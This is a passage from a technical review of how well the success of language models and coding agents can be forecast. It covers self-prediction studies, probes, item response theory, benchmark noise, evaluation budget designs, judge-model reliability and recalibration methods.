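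One objection is that models may simply predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found no extra advantage for self-prediction after controlling for similarity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) likewise cautions that differences between two models can produce the advantage without introspection. This matters less for forecasting than for the claim that models can introspect, because a better prediction is useful whether it comes from introspection or similarity.

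Later experiments gave mixed results:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict their own and each other's behavior. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
- In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models couldn't tell whether their own text came from a high or a low temperature setting, and did no better than other models judging the same text.
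- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite. A model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behavior on other questions more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The advantage appeared in every model family.

Success is harder to predict than the properties in the Binder experiments. A model can predict the second character of its response by producing the response internally, but to predict whether the response is right, it also needs the correct answer. The trained models also couldn't predict properties of long responses, such as the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Programs and software repairs are longer still. Self-prediction had no advantage when the task was to predict whether a model would give in to a user's objection, a behavior that Blandfort and Pawar also tested. Llama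 predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Researchers have been asking models whether they know an answer before they give it since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they know it. According to Binder and colleagues, that study's comparisons between models were mixed but generally favored self-prediction.

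A model might have private knowledge of whether it will succeed that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. The probes used only the activity while the model read the question, so they made their forecasts before it answered. On complete test sets, probes of another model usually predicted a model's success about as well as probes of the model itself. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one model would succeed were also good evidence about the other.

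When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes of the model itself did about 5% better on factual questions, a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if a model's activity shows whether it has found a fact in memory, which differs between models, while success at mathematics depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

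The 5% advantage may exaggerate the value of private knowledge. On these questions the other model always has the opposite result, so a signal that the other model will succeed is misleading about the first. The advantage also applies to only about a fifth of factual questions, and an evaluator can't tell in advance which ones they are. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use in a stated forecast.

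### Training models to forecast

Training can make stated confidence much more informative. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed. They converted this agreement into a probability of being right and trained the model to state that probability after seeing the question once. Because each training target was based on several samples, it contained less seed noise than a single right-or-wrong result would.

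Training raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC by 0.17 on average and lowered its calibration error by 0.57. On a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy changed by only about 1 point, so the model had mainly become better at judging its answers. The gains were smaller in law and medicine, which the training hadn't covered. However, the model stated its confidence along with its answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would predict its success before answering.

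Training models to state a number also didn't reliably make them better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, nor did training on the choice reliably improve the numbers. Training on both tasks together brought broader gains.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true forecast. They asked a model in one prompt whether it knew the answer to a trivia question, and asked the question itself in a separate prompt. Their measure, d′, compares how often a model says it knows the answer to questions it gets right with how often it says so for questions it gets wrong, after converting both rates to z-scores. It is zero if the two rates are the same.

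This comparison helps identify forecasts that look good only because a model usually succeeds. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no forecasts were right 90.7% of the time, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been right more often. Its published rates imply that it predicted success on about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.68.

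Park and colleagues then trained five small models. They randomly changed a model's parameters, tested the resulting variants and moved the model towards the variants that did best. The reward counted both correct answers and correct forecasts.

| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
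| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

All five ended up close to GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), although they knew far fewer answers. Training also changed the success rate that most of them were supposed to forecast. Qwen2.5 3B's rate rose by more than 15 points, so forecasts based on the old rate would have been far too low. The smallest model is the clearest case, because its d′ rose sharply while its accuracy hardly moved. Park and colleagues didn't train other models on the same examples, so the gains could reflect a better sense of which questions are hard for small models in general.

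Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict what the records described, but the gains didn't carry over to other kinds of evaluation. The training also changed the models' behavior, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before training. An evaluator who trains a model to forecast its own success therefore has to measure its success rate again afterwards.

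A model's self-predictions sometimes follow changes in its behavior. Binder and colleagues further trained a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, using responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but no examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The predictions were again about short responses, and nobody appears to have run the same test on forecasts of success.

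## What makes an evaluator's forecasts unreliable?

An evaluator forecasts a model's success by extrapolating from existing results. The forecast may be about new items, new tasks, a new model or a new training run, and different sources of variance limit its reliability in each case.

| What is new | What the evaluator already has | What limits the forecast most |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The model's results on other items of the same kind | Item |
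| Tasks | The model's results on other tasks | Task |
| Model | Other models' results on the same items | Interactions of model with item and task |
| Training run | Other trained versions of the same base model | Training seed and its interaction with item |

If the forecast is about a single attempt, the random seed limits its accuracy in all four cases, because even a perfect forecaster can't score below the Brier floor.

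### New items

The simplest forecast gives every item the model's average success rate, so easy and hard items get the same forecast. To do better, evaluators describe each item with a list of numbers. They then use items the model has already attempted to train a standard classifier that predicts success from those numbers. The forecasts are poor if the numbers leave out whatever makes an item hard for the model.

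Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, described test items with numbers that people can interpret. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands that an item can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or volume of work. A language model used the rubrics to rate each item on each demand, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The 16,108 rated items, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, form a test battery called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

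For each of 15 models, the researchers trained one predictor on the 19 numbers and two on the question text. The table shows each predictor's average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Predictor based on | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| A fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings (numerical summaries of the words) | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

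On known tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked items as well as the ratings did, but its calibration error was higher (0.04 against 0.01). It also took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the predictor based on ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip.

Some of the 0.839 AUROC probably comes from telling benchmarks apart. AUROC compares each success with each failure, and if the 20 benchmarks were equal in size, at least 95% of these pairs would span two benchmarks. A predictor could therefore do well by recognizing which benchmark a question resembles, even if it couldn't rank the questions within any benchmark.

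*Messier* (2026), a collection of agent benchmarks, used the instructions for 9,299 problems to predict how difficult the problems were for agents. The predictions correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.484, compared with 0.465 for a baseline. Standardizing difficulty within each benchmark lowered the correlation to 0.263 and the baseline's to −0.081. The baseline had evidently relied on differences between benchmarks, whereas the instructions also contained some information about which problems within a benchmark are harder.

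Forecasts within a single benchmark can be close to chance. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 41 models with 12 predictors based on text embeddings, using the models' results on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro. Most of the 492 pairs did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The pairs did worse on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Word embeddings reached 0.805 on ADeLe's 20 benchmarks, but the two studies used different models and embeddings, so pooling benchmarks may not explain the whole gap.

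Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how useful the forecasts would be in practice. Suppose a user rejects every question with a forecast below some threshold and gives the model only the rest. The "predictably valid region" is the largest share of questions the user can keep while holding the error rate below a chosen limit. The best model got 75% of the questions right, so someone who knew every outcome in advance could keep 83% of the questions and still have 90% accuracy. With the actual forecasts, the region was fairly large for 80% accuracy but drastically smaller for 90%. People don't seem to be much better at forecasting. In a 2024 quiz by Nicholas Carlini, which the paper cites, people only marginally beat random guessing when predicting GPT-4's successes.

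ADeLe appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but the ADeLe Team points out that its first version dates from March 2025 and that much more powerful models and agents have been released since. ADeLe also has very few items at the top of its scales, which makes it harder to find where strong models fail. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what models can do to what they tend to do.

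For coding agents, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. The simplest version gives each agent an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Ge and colleagues estimate the difficulties from many agents' results, then train a regression to predict difficulty from the problem statement, the surrounding code, the reference solution and the tests. For a new problem, they combine the predicted difficulty with the agent's known ability.

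On unseen problems from SWE-bench Verified, this method had an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 when given only the problem statement. The lower figure is more relevant for a new problem, which has no reference solution yet. Both figures are higher than they would be for a single agent, because they include easy comparisons between strong and weak agents.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) quotes those two results and examines what such figures mean for predicting a particular run. In its opening example, an agent solves one problem in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its problem's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.50 on either problem alone, because all ten runs of a problem get the same forecast.

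The same thing happens on a larger scale in the repeated-run datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, where more than 99.93% of pairs of one successful and one failed run involved different problems or different agents. A predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each problem reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.50, which is chance level, within a problem.

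Failing to distinguish successful from failed runs of the same problem is a serious fault in a monitor that is supposed to detect a failing run, but not in a forecast made before the attempt, because nobody can predict the seed. Reported AUROCs for published monitors are often 0.85 to 0.94, but early in a run the monitors in this study had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same problem. They did better later in the run and on weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only once this same-problem AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

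### New tasks

A predictor that works on known tasks may rely on patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The ADeLe predictor's AUROC fell by only 0.03 on new tasks but by 0.09 on new benchmarks. The drop varied by model. For GPT-4o the AUROC was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for the reasoning model o1 it was 0.81 and 0.71. The training data cover the two facets unevenly, with thousands of items but only 20 benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that 20 benchmarks include too few combinations of demands, so a new benchmark often requires a combination missing from that data.

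The embedding predictor did worse than chance on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. The method of testing may be partly responsible. Suppose a model solves 80% of one benchmark and 40% of another, and a predictor learns only the average of its training data. It forecasts 40% on the easy benchmark after training on the hard one, and 80% on the hard benchmark after training on the easy one. If the two benchmarks are the same size, its pooled AUROC is 0.29, although it has no information about individual items. The slightly negative baseline in *Messier* may have a similar cause.

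Even tasks that use the same data can differ greatly. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* tested four models on 31 datasets covering subjects such as income, disease and taxi rides. For each row, the model estimated the probability of an outcome without seeing any labeled examples. The models also predicted other columns, which added 285 tasks. Each task's score is an AUC, the same measure as AUROC, but here it is the result being forecast, not a grade for the forecast.

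GPT-4o-mini's AUC was above 0.9 on some columns and below 0.5 on others, often within the same dataset. Sampling noise is too small to explain this, since an AUC of 0.72 measured on 1,000 rows has a standard error of about 0.016 if the outcomes are evenly split. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B's.

A 19% share means that the scores on two tasks from the same dataset correlate at only about 0.19. Averaging over more tasks helps, but not much. With k tasks already measured, the expected correlation between their average and the score on a new task is

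0.19 × √[k / (1 + 0.19(k − 1))]

This gives a correlation of 0.36 for nine tasks and at most 0.44 for any number of tasks, which helps explain why one of the study's methods failed. The researchers tried to forecast the score on each dataset's main task from the average score on its other columns, about nine per dataset, and found little relationship for any model. With 31 datasets, even a true correlation of 0.36 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

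Some columns are harder to predict from the others. To allow for this, the researchers divided each score by the AUC of XGBoost, a conventional method trained on labeled data. Differences between datasets then accounted for 53% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama, so the models do seem to be better at some subjects than others. This is useful for understanding their skills, but less useful to a forecaster, who usually doesn't know how predictable a new column is.

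The models didn't reliably predict their own skill when asked. The researchers described each dataset and its outcome and asked for a predicted AUC, a rating from 1 to 5 or a rating from 0 to 1. The three smaller models' answers were unrelated to their scores, while GPT-4o's were somewhat informative.

The best signal of how well a model would score was how much its probability estimates varied across unlabeled rows. Their standard deviation explained 60% of the variance in GPT-4o's scores and 27% in Llama's. Models often fail by giving nearly the same estimate for every row, which an evaluator can see without knowing the outcomes. There were large exceptions, so the researchers recommend the measure for screening tasks but not as a substitute for testing on labeled data.

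### New models

When a new model comes out, an evaluator can forecast its results from those of other models. This works to the extent that the same items are hard for all of them. Let σ²(i) be the variance in difficulty that the models share, and σ²(mi) the variance of the model-item interaction. If the evaluator averages the success rates of K other models on each item, the expected correlation with the new model's true success rates is

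r = σ²(i) / √{[σ²(i) + σ²(mi)] × [σ²(i) + σ²(mi)/K]}

The numerator contains only the shared difficulty, because the quirks of different models are unrelated. Averaging over more models removes their quirks but not the new model's.

| σ²(mi) / σ²(i) | 1 other model | 5 other models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
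| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The second row corresponds to Messing's estimates for MMLU questions within a category. Checking the forecasts against single runs would lower all of these correlations further.

The interaction can be small for one kind of behavior and large for another. Blandfort and Pawar forecast each model's rates from the average of the other models' measured rates. The correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.53 over all nine evaluations, but 0.83 for accuracy in MMLU subjects, 0.89 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, and −0.09 for breaking an airline's rules. In the zero-shot study, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's and Llama's scores across datasets was about 0.70, which is between these extremes.

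Item response theory in its simplest form leaves out the interaction between model and task, because ability and difficulty are both main effects on the log-odds scale. If algebra is easier than law for one model, it must be easier for every other model. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted this version to agents' results and got an AUC of 0.937, which suggests that main effects capture much of the pattern. But the researchers calculated this AUC on the same results they used to estimate the abilities and difficulties, so it overstates how well the method would forecast new results. The paper also notes that an estimated difficulty may reflect noise, strict grading or a problem that is impossible to solve.

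Ge and colleagues use the same additive idea to forecast new agents. They treat an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the language model and one for its scaffold, so they can forecast a combination that nobody has tested. The method needs earlier results for both the language model and the scaffold, so it can't forecast an entirely new language model. It also assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally on the log-odds scale. Messing's estimate of the interaction between model and harness suggests this is only approximately true.

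The model-task interaction is the main danger in forecasting how models will rank on a new benchmark. It was the largest component of variance in the scaffolding study's safety scores.

All of these methods assume that past models are representative of future ones. The ADeLe Team argues that they aren't, because the population of models changes every few months. Statistical methods miss any capability that nearly every model in a generation has, or that nearly every model lacks, because it explains no variance. The team cites three analyses of language models that found one, two and three underlying capabilities, respectively. ADeLe avoids this problem by fixing its scales in advance, but the evaluator must first run the new model on the battery, which costs more than reusing other models' results.

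### New training runs

Training the same base model twice with different seeds can produce models with different strengths. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training data and the random starting values. An evaluator who wants to know what a training method will do has to treat the training run as a facet, because the existing run is only one of many possible runs.

Duan's study of gains from reinforcement learning gives an idea of how much this matters. It covers mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved. The variance in how much a single training run improved each problem splits as follows:

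| Source | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem effect shared by all runs | 28% | 36% |
| Sampling noise | 5% | 7% |
| Remainder, specific to the run | 67% | 57% |

Duan had 64 answers per problem from each trained model, so sampling noise is small and more answers would hardly help. Most of the variance comes from differences between training runs. The runs came from different groups and also differed in training data and algorithm, so the variance due to the training seed alone may be much smaller.

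The noise ceilings of 0.89 and 0.90 for independent runs are compatible with these shares because they apply to gains averaged over five and eight runs, and averaging removes most of what is specific to each run. The ceiling for forecasting one new run is much lower. Single runs with separate baselines correlate at 0.37 and 0.28, so a forecaster who knew the shared effect perfectly could expect correlations of only about 0.61 and 0.53 (the square roots of those values) with a single new run.

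The gains of an already trained model gave the best forecasts of a new run's gains, beating the best signal from the base model in 17 of 18 cases and a larger model's success rate in 16 of 18. Features of the problems themselves helped very little. Duan had a language model label each problem's topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and other features, but for the first base model these labels captured only 2% of the explainable variance. ADeLe's ratings show that such features can help predict whether a model will succeed, but they seem less useful for predicting where training will help.

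The results also transfer poorly between base models. On 152 problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains correlated at 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.42). Noise can't explain the low correlation, because the noise ceilings on the same problems were 0.90 and 0.91, and correcting for them raises the correlation only to about 0.31. So which problems improve depends mainly on the interaction between base model and problem.

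Developers face a similar problem when they forecast how a large model will perform before training it. They train several small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their scores, and extrapolate it to the larger size. The large model's score comes from a single training run, so even a perfect curve would not match it exactly. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these forecast errors are larger on noisier benchmarks.

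Training a large model many times would be too expensive, so researchers measured noise within one run by comparing scores from copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved towards the end of training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, scores from the last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. To check this method, the researchers trained ten small models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Across benchmarks, variation between checkpoints explained 82% of the differences in noise from starting values and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. Checkpoints can therefore be used to identify which benchmarks are noisy, although the amount of noise may differ from that between separate runs.

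Heineman and colleagues then forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks. Noisier benchmarks had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. With 30 benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Part of the correlation may also arise because they divide both the noise and the forecast error by the score. A one-point miss is 2% of a score of 50 but 10% of a score of 10, so benchmarks with low scores tend to look both noisier and harder to forecast.

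Reducing the noise gives better evidence that it causes some of the error. When the researchers averaged the small models' scores over several checkpoints before fitting the curve, the forecasts improved on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. If averaging made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, forecasts would improve on 20 or more of them about 5% of the time.

A low-noise benchmark can still be a poor guide to which training data is best. Heineman and colleagues used small models trained on 25 different collections of text to predict how models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same collections, would rank. Noise alone barely predicted how often the small models ranked a pair of collections correctly. The ratio of the spread between models' scores to the noise was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.79 with this accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scores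 barely changed between checkpoints, but the models' scores were so close together that even a little noise could reverse their order.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't necessarily remove this noise. Some benchmarks, such as BoolQ with its yes-or-no questions, are large enough to keep sampling error low, yet their scores still vary considerably between checkpoints. If a few more training steps make a model more inclined to answer "yes", many of its answers change together, and averaging over more questions of the same kind doesn't cancel the change.

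## Which design changes would make forecasts more reliable?

An evaluator can improve either the forecast or the test of it. Averaging a model's answers to several versions of the forecast question changes the forecast that a user acts on. Running the benchmark under more prompt wordings doesn't change the forecast, but it makes it easier to tell whether the forecast is right. Either change can raise the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, even though the second doesn't make the forecasts more useful.

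| Fault | Remedy | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in single runs | Repeat runs for forecasts about particular items; add items or tasks for forecasts about averages | The test |
| One prompt wording stands in for many | Use several wordings | The test |
| A few tasks stand in for many | Use more tasks, with fewer items in each | The test, and any forecast based on past results |
| The forecast changes with the elicitation wording | Average over phrasings and response scales | The forecast |
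| Forecasts are too high (or too low) by a constant amount | Recalibrate on known outcomes | The forecast |
| Forecasts don't separate successes from failures | Give the forecaster new information, or train it on outcomes | The forecast |

### How to spend 200 calls, or 800

Suppose a forecast concerns a model's average success rate over new tasks, and the variance components are those of the worked example. The evaluator tests T tasks with I items each, gives every item W wordings and runs each combination R times. The error variance of the measured average is then

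0.030/T + 0.090/(TI) + 0.002/W + 0.005/(TW) + 0.015/(TIW) + 0.080/(TIWR)

The next table evaluates each term for four designs, in squared percentage points (0.0001 is one squared point).

| Source of error | 4 tasks × 50 items | 20 tasks × 10 items | 20 × 10, four runs | 20 × 10, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 75 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Item within task | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wording | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
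| Task × wording | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Item × wording | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Seed | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 116.8 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 26.3 |
| Standard error | 10.8 points | 6.8 points | 6.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Calls | 200 | 200 | 800 | 800 |

With 200 calls, using 20 tasks instead of 4 lowers the standard error from 0.108 to 0.068. Running each item four times, for 800 calls in total, lowers it only to 0.066, because the seed contributes little of the error. Using the 800 calls for four wordings instead lowers it to 0.051. A forecast that is 15 points too high is off by 1.4 standard errors in the 4-task design and 2.9 in the design with 20 tasks and four wordings.

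An evaluator can test several wordings without adding calls by splitting the items among them. With five wordings and ten items per task, each wording goes to two items in each task, and the total stays at 200 calls. The wording term falls to 4 and the task-wording term to 0.5, for a standard error of 5.4 points, which is lower than that of the 800-call design with four repeats. Because each item gets only one wording, its difficulty is mixed up with the effect of that wording, so this design suits forecasts of averages better than forecasts of single items.

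Repeated runs help much more when the forecast has a narrow scope. If it covers only these 200 items under this one wording, the seed is the only source of error, and four runs cut the standard error from 2 points to 1.

The seed term depends only on the total number of calls, so a call on a new item averages out as much seed noise as a repeat does, and it also reduces the item term. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for models that grade answers, except that more repeats at a fixed budget do reduce noise that enters through squares. Quantities such as the Brier floor involve squared success rates, so estimating them requires repeated runs even when estimating the average does not.

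### Do such projections come true?

The best check so far is in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which predicted the noise in benchmark scores from pilot data and then measured it on other data. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which turns each template for a school mathematics problem into many variants with different names and numbers, so a template is in effect a very narrow task. For samples of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, the standard deviation of a small mathematics model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates.

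The loss depends on ρ, the share of the variance that items from the same source have in common. With V items per source, clustering multiplies the standard deviation by roughly

√[1 + (V − 1)ρ]

For GSM-Symbolic, scores on variants of the same template were strongly correlated (ρ was about 0.74), so a second variant added little information. Going from five variants per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

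In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the 500 software repair problems come from 12 code repositories, but the repository accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Taking 40 problems from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so those 40 problems gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Advice to add tasks should therefore be based on an estimate of ρ. In the worked example, tasks account for 14% of the single-answer variance, which lies between these two cases.

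Qiu's planning formula also accounts for the share of the available pool that the evaluator samples. If the evaluator uses eight of a benchmark's ten eligible repositories, the formula multiplies the variance between repositories by 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, since few repositories are left out. With this correction, the formula predicted from GSM-Symbolic pilot data that the ten-template design would be 3.49 times as noisy as the 100-template design, and the measured ratio on separate questions was 3.52. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and single predictions missed by up to 16%. Without the correction, errors ranged from 13% to 35% across the two benchmarks.

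Planning an evaluation can require no new model calls when earlier results exist. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of three earlier systems predicted the noise for a typical new system almost as well as the results of ten. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation of 100 problems, so it is worth running only if the evaluator reuses the estimate.

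The usual formula for a confidence interval treats all 100 problems as independent. With ten templates, Qiu found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the accuracy over the whole pool only 51% of the time, so an exact forecast of that accuracy would have appeared wrong in about half of the tests. Widening the intervals by the square-root factor above raised their coverage to 93–98% for single-attempt scores on concentrated designs. It didn't work for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

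### Budget experiments with wordings and judges

Messing simulated three ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on MMLU, with questions drawn from a pool of 200. Two designs used a single wording, one asking each question three times and the other asking each question once. The third estimated the variance components from a 30-question pilot, then allocated each further call where a D study projected the largest gain. It went through the remaining 170 questions before adding wordings.

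The design with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design, depending on the budget. With three runs per question, the same budget covers only a third as many questions, which by itself would multiply the sampling error by √3, or about 1.7. The design with single runs had about the same error as the guided design until it ran out of questions, after which its error stopped falling. At large budgets the guided design had about half the error of the single-run design because it could still average over prompt wordings. Wording accounted for a small share of the variance in this benchmark, but it was the remaining source of error once the questions were used up.

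In Messing's safety data, where judge models decide whether a response is safe, the gains came from using more judges and more wordings of the grading instructions. Using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, cuts the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Nine times as many fully independent observations would have cut it by 67%. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of everything reduces the error by only another 5% and costs 120 times as much as the original design. Using fewer items and more judges reduces the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

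These safety figures are projections, and the judge component is uncertain because it rests on only three judges. Messing's data from Chatbot Arena provide an outside check, because people had voted on the same pairs of answers. When one judge model graded the answers, its preferences agreed with the human vote in 67.0% of matches. Averaging three judges and five wordings raised this to 72.5%. When the judges compared the two answers directly, the gain was much smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

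Kishore's simulated ratings support the same advice for forecasts about which individual responses will receive high ratings. A single call has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74. Five repeats of that call raise it to 0.78, while one call to each of three models raises it to 0.87. Crossing two wordings with two models takes four calls and raises it to 0.88.

### When a repeat is worth its price

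The comparisons so far treat a new item as if it cost no more than another run. A good new problem can be expensive, because someone has to write it, check it and keep it out of training data. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per problem that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget:

R* = √[(seed variance × cost of a problem) / (item variance × cost of a run)]

In their coding data, the seed variance was 0.28 times the item variance, so the best number of runs per problem, R*, is 0.53 times the square root of the ratio of the cost of a new problem to the cost of a run. Repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Precision changes little around the optimum. If problems cost ten times more than the evaluator assumed, staying with five runs makes the interval only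 1.3% wider than the best number of runs would.

Zhou and colleagues see a stronger reason to repeat runs: the size of the seed component cannot be estimated from one run per item, but two or three are enough. Without that estimate, analysts tend to pool all the runs as if they were independent. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

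The number of repeated runs can also vary by item. Items that the model solves half the time need many more runs than items it always solves. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) applies this to judge models by estimating how much the grades for each answer vary and sending further calls to the answers whose grades vary most. On two datasets, this method had a smaller worst-case error than equal allocation at the same budget. For benchmark scores, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) allocates repeated runs across a fixed set of coding problems and calculates the interval from the disagreements within each problem. With 1,100 outputs per model, its intervals were narrower than those of a uniform design for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. This makes the score on that benchmark more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice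 of problems.

### Better scoring instead of more calls

Changing how judges grade can improve reliability more than adding judges. Anand had judges grade the same answers to MT-Bench prompts both with a general 0-to-5 rubric and with the benchmark's own procedure, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Across the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges common to both datasets, the benchmark's procedure raised the share of variance due to real differences between systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. With 30 items, the number of judges needed for a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

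The reduction available today is probably smaller than the drop from 18 to 3. Anand's wider panel included judges that few people would now choose, and with six current judges the general rubric needed only five. Also, the comparison changed the template, the scale and the reference answers together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Asking judges which of two answers is better almost removes their disagreement about systems, as the previous results on pairwise grading showed, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This bias varied between systems, so subtracting a constant won't remove it. Running every comparison in both orders will, but it doubles the number of judgments. A win-rate forecast made without specifying the order could be off by more than 7.0 points, the median improvement that Anand found in published comparisons.

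Anand also tried choosing items on which systems differ, which raised the variance between systems more than 200-fold in a small pilot. This is a good way to rank systems with few items, but it changes the universe of items that the scores represent. A forecast about ordinary user requests needs a test on ordinary user requests, including those that every system handles equally well.

### Recalibration

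The simplest recalibration subtracts the average gap between forecasts and outcomes. A more flexible method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and outcomes:

log[new / (1 − new)] = a × log[old / (1 − old)] + b

Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as a is positive, the forecasts keep the same order and therefore the same AUROC.

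The value of the correction depends on how precisely the bias can be estimated from the outcomes. Suppose an evaluator estimates a constant bias from 20 tasks with 10 items each, in one wording, and then applies the correction to tasks in general. If the average forecast is steady, the estimated bias has a standard error of 6.8 points, which adds an expected 0.068² = 0.0047 to the Brier score. Removing a 15-point bias saves 0.0225, far more than the error adds, but removing a 5-point bias saves only 0.0025, so on average the correction would make the score worse.

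*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling separately in each scientific domain, which shows how much of a poor score can come from the level of the forecasts alone. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models not trained on the task, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three models that were. The ranking barely changed. The fit used known outcomes from the same domains, so an evaluator entering a new domain should expect a smaller improvement.

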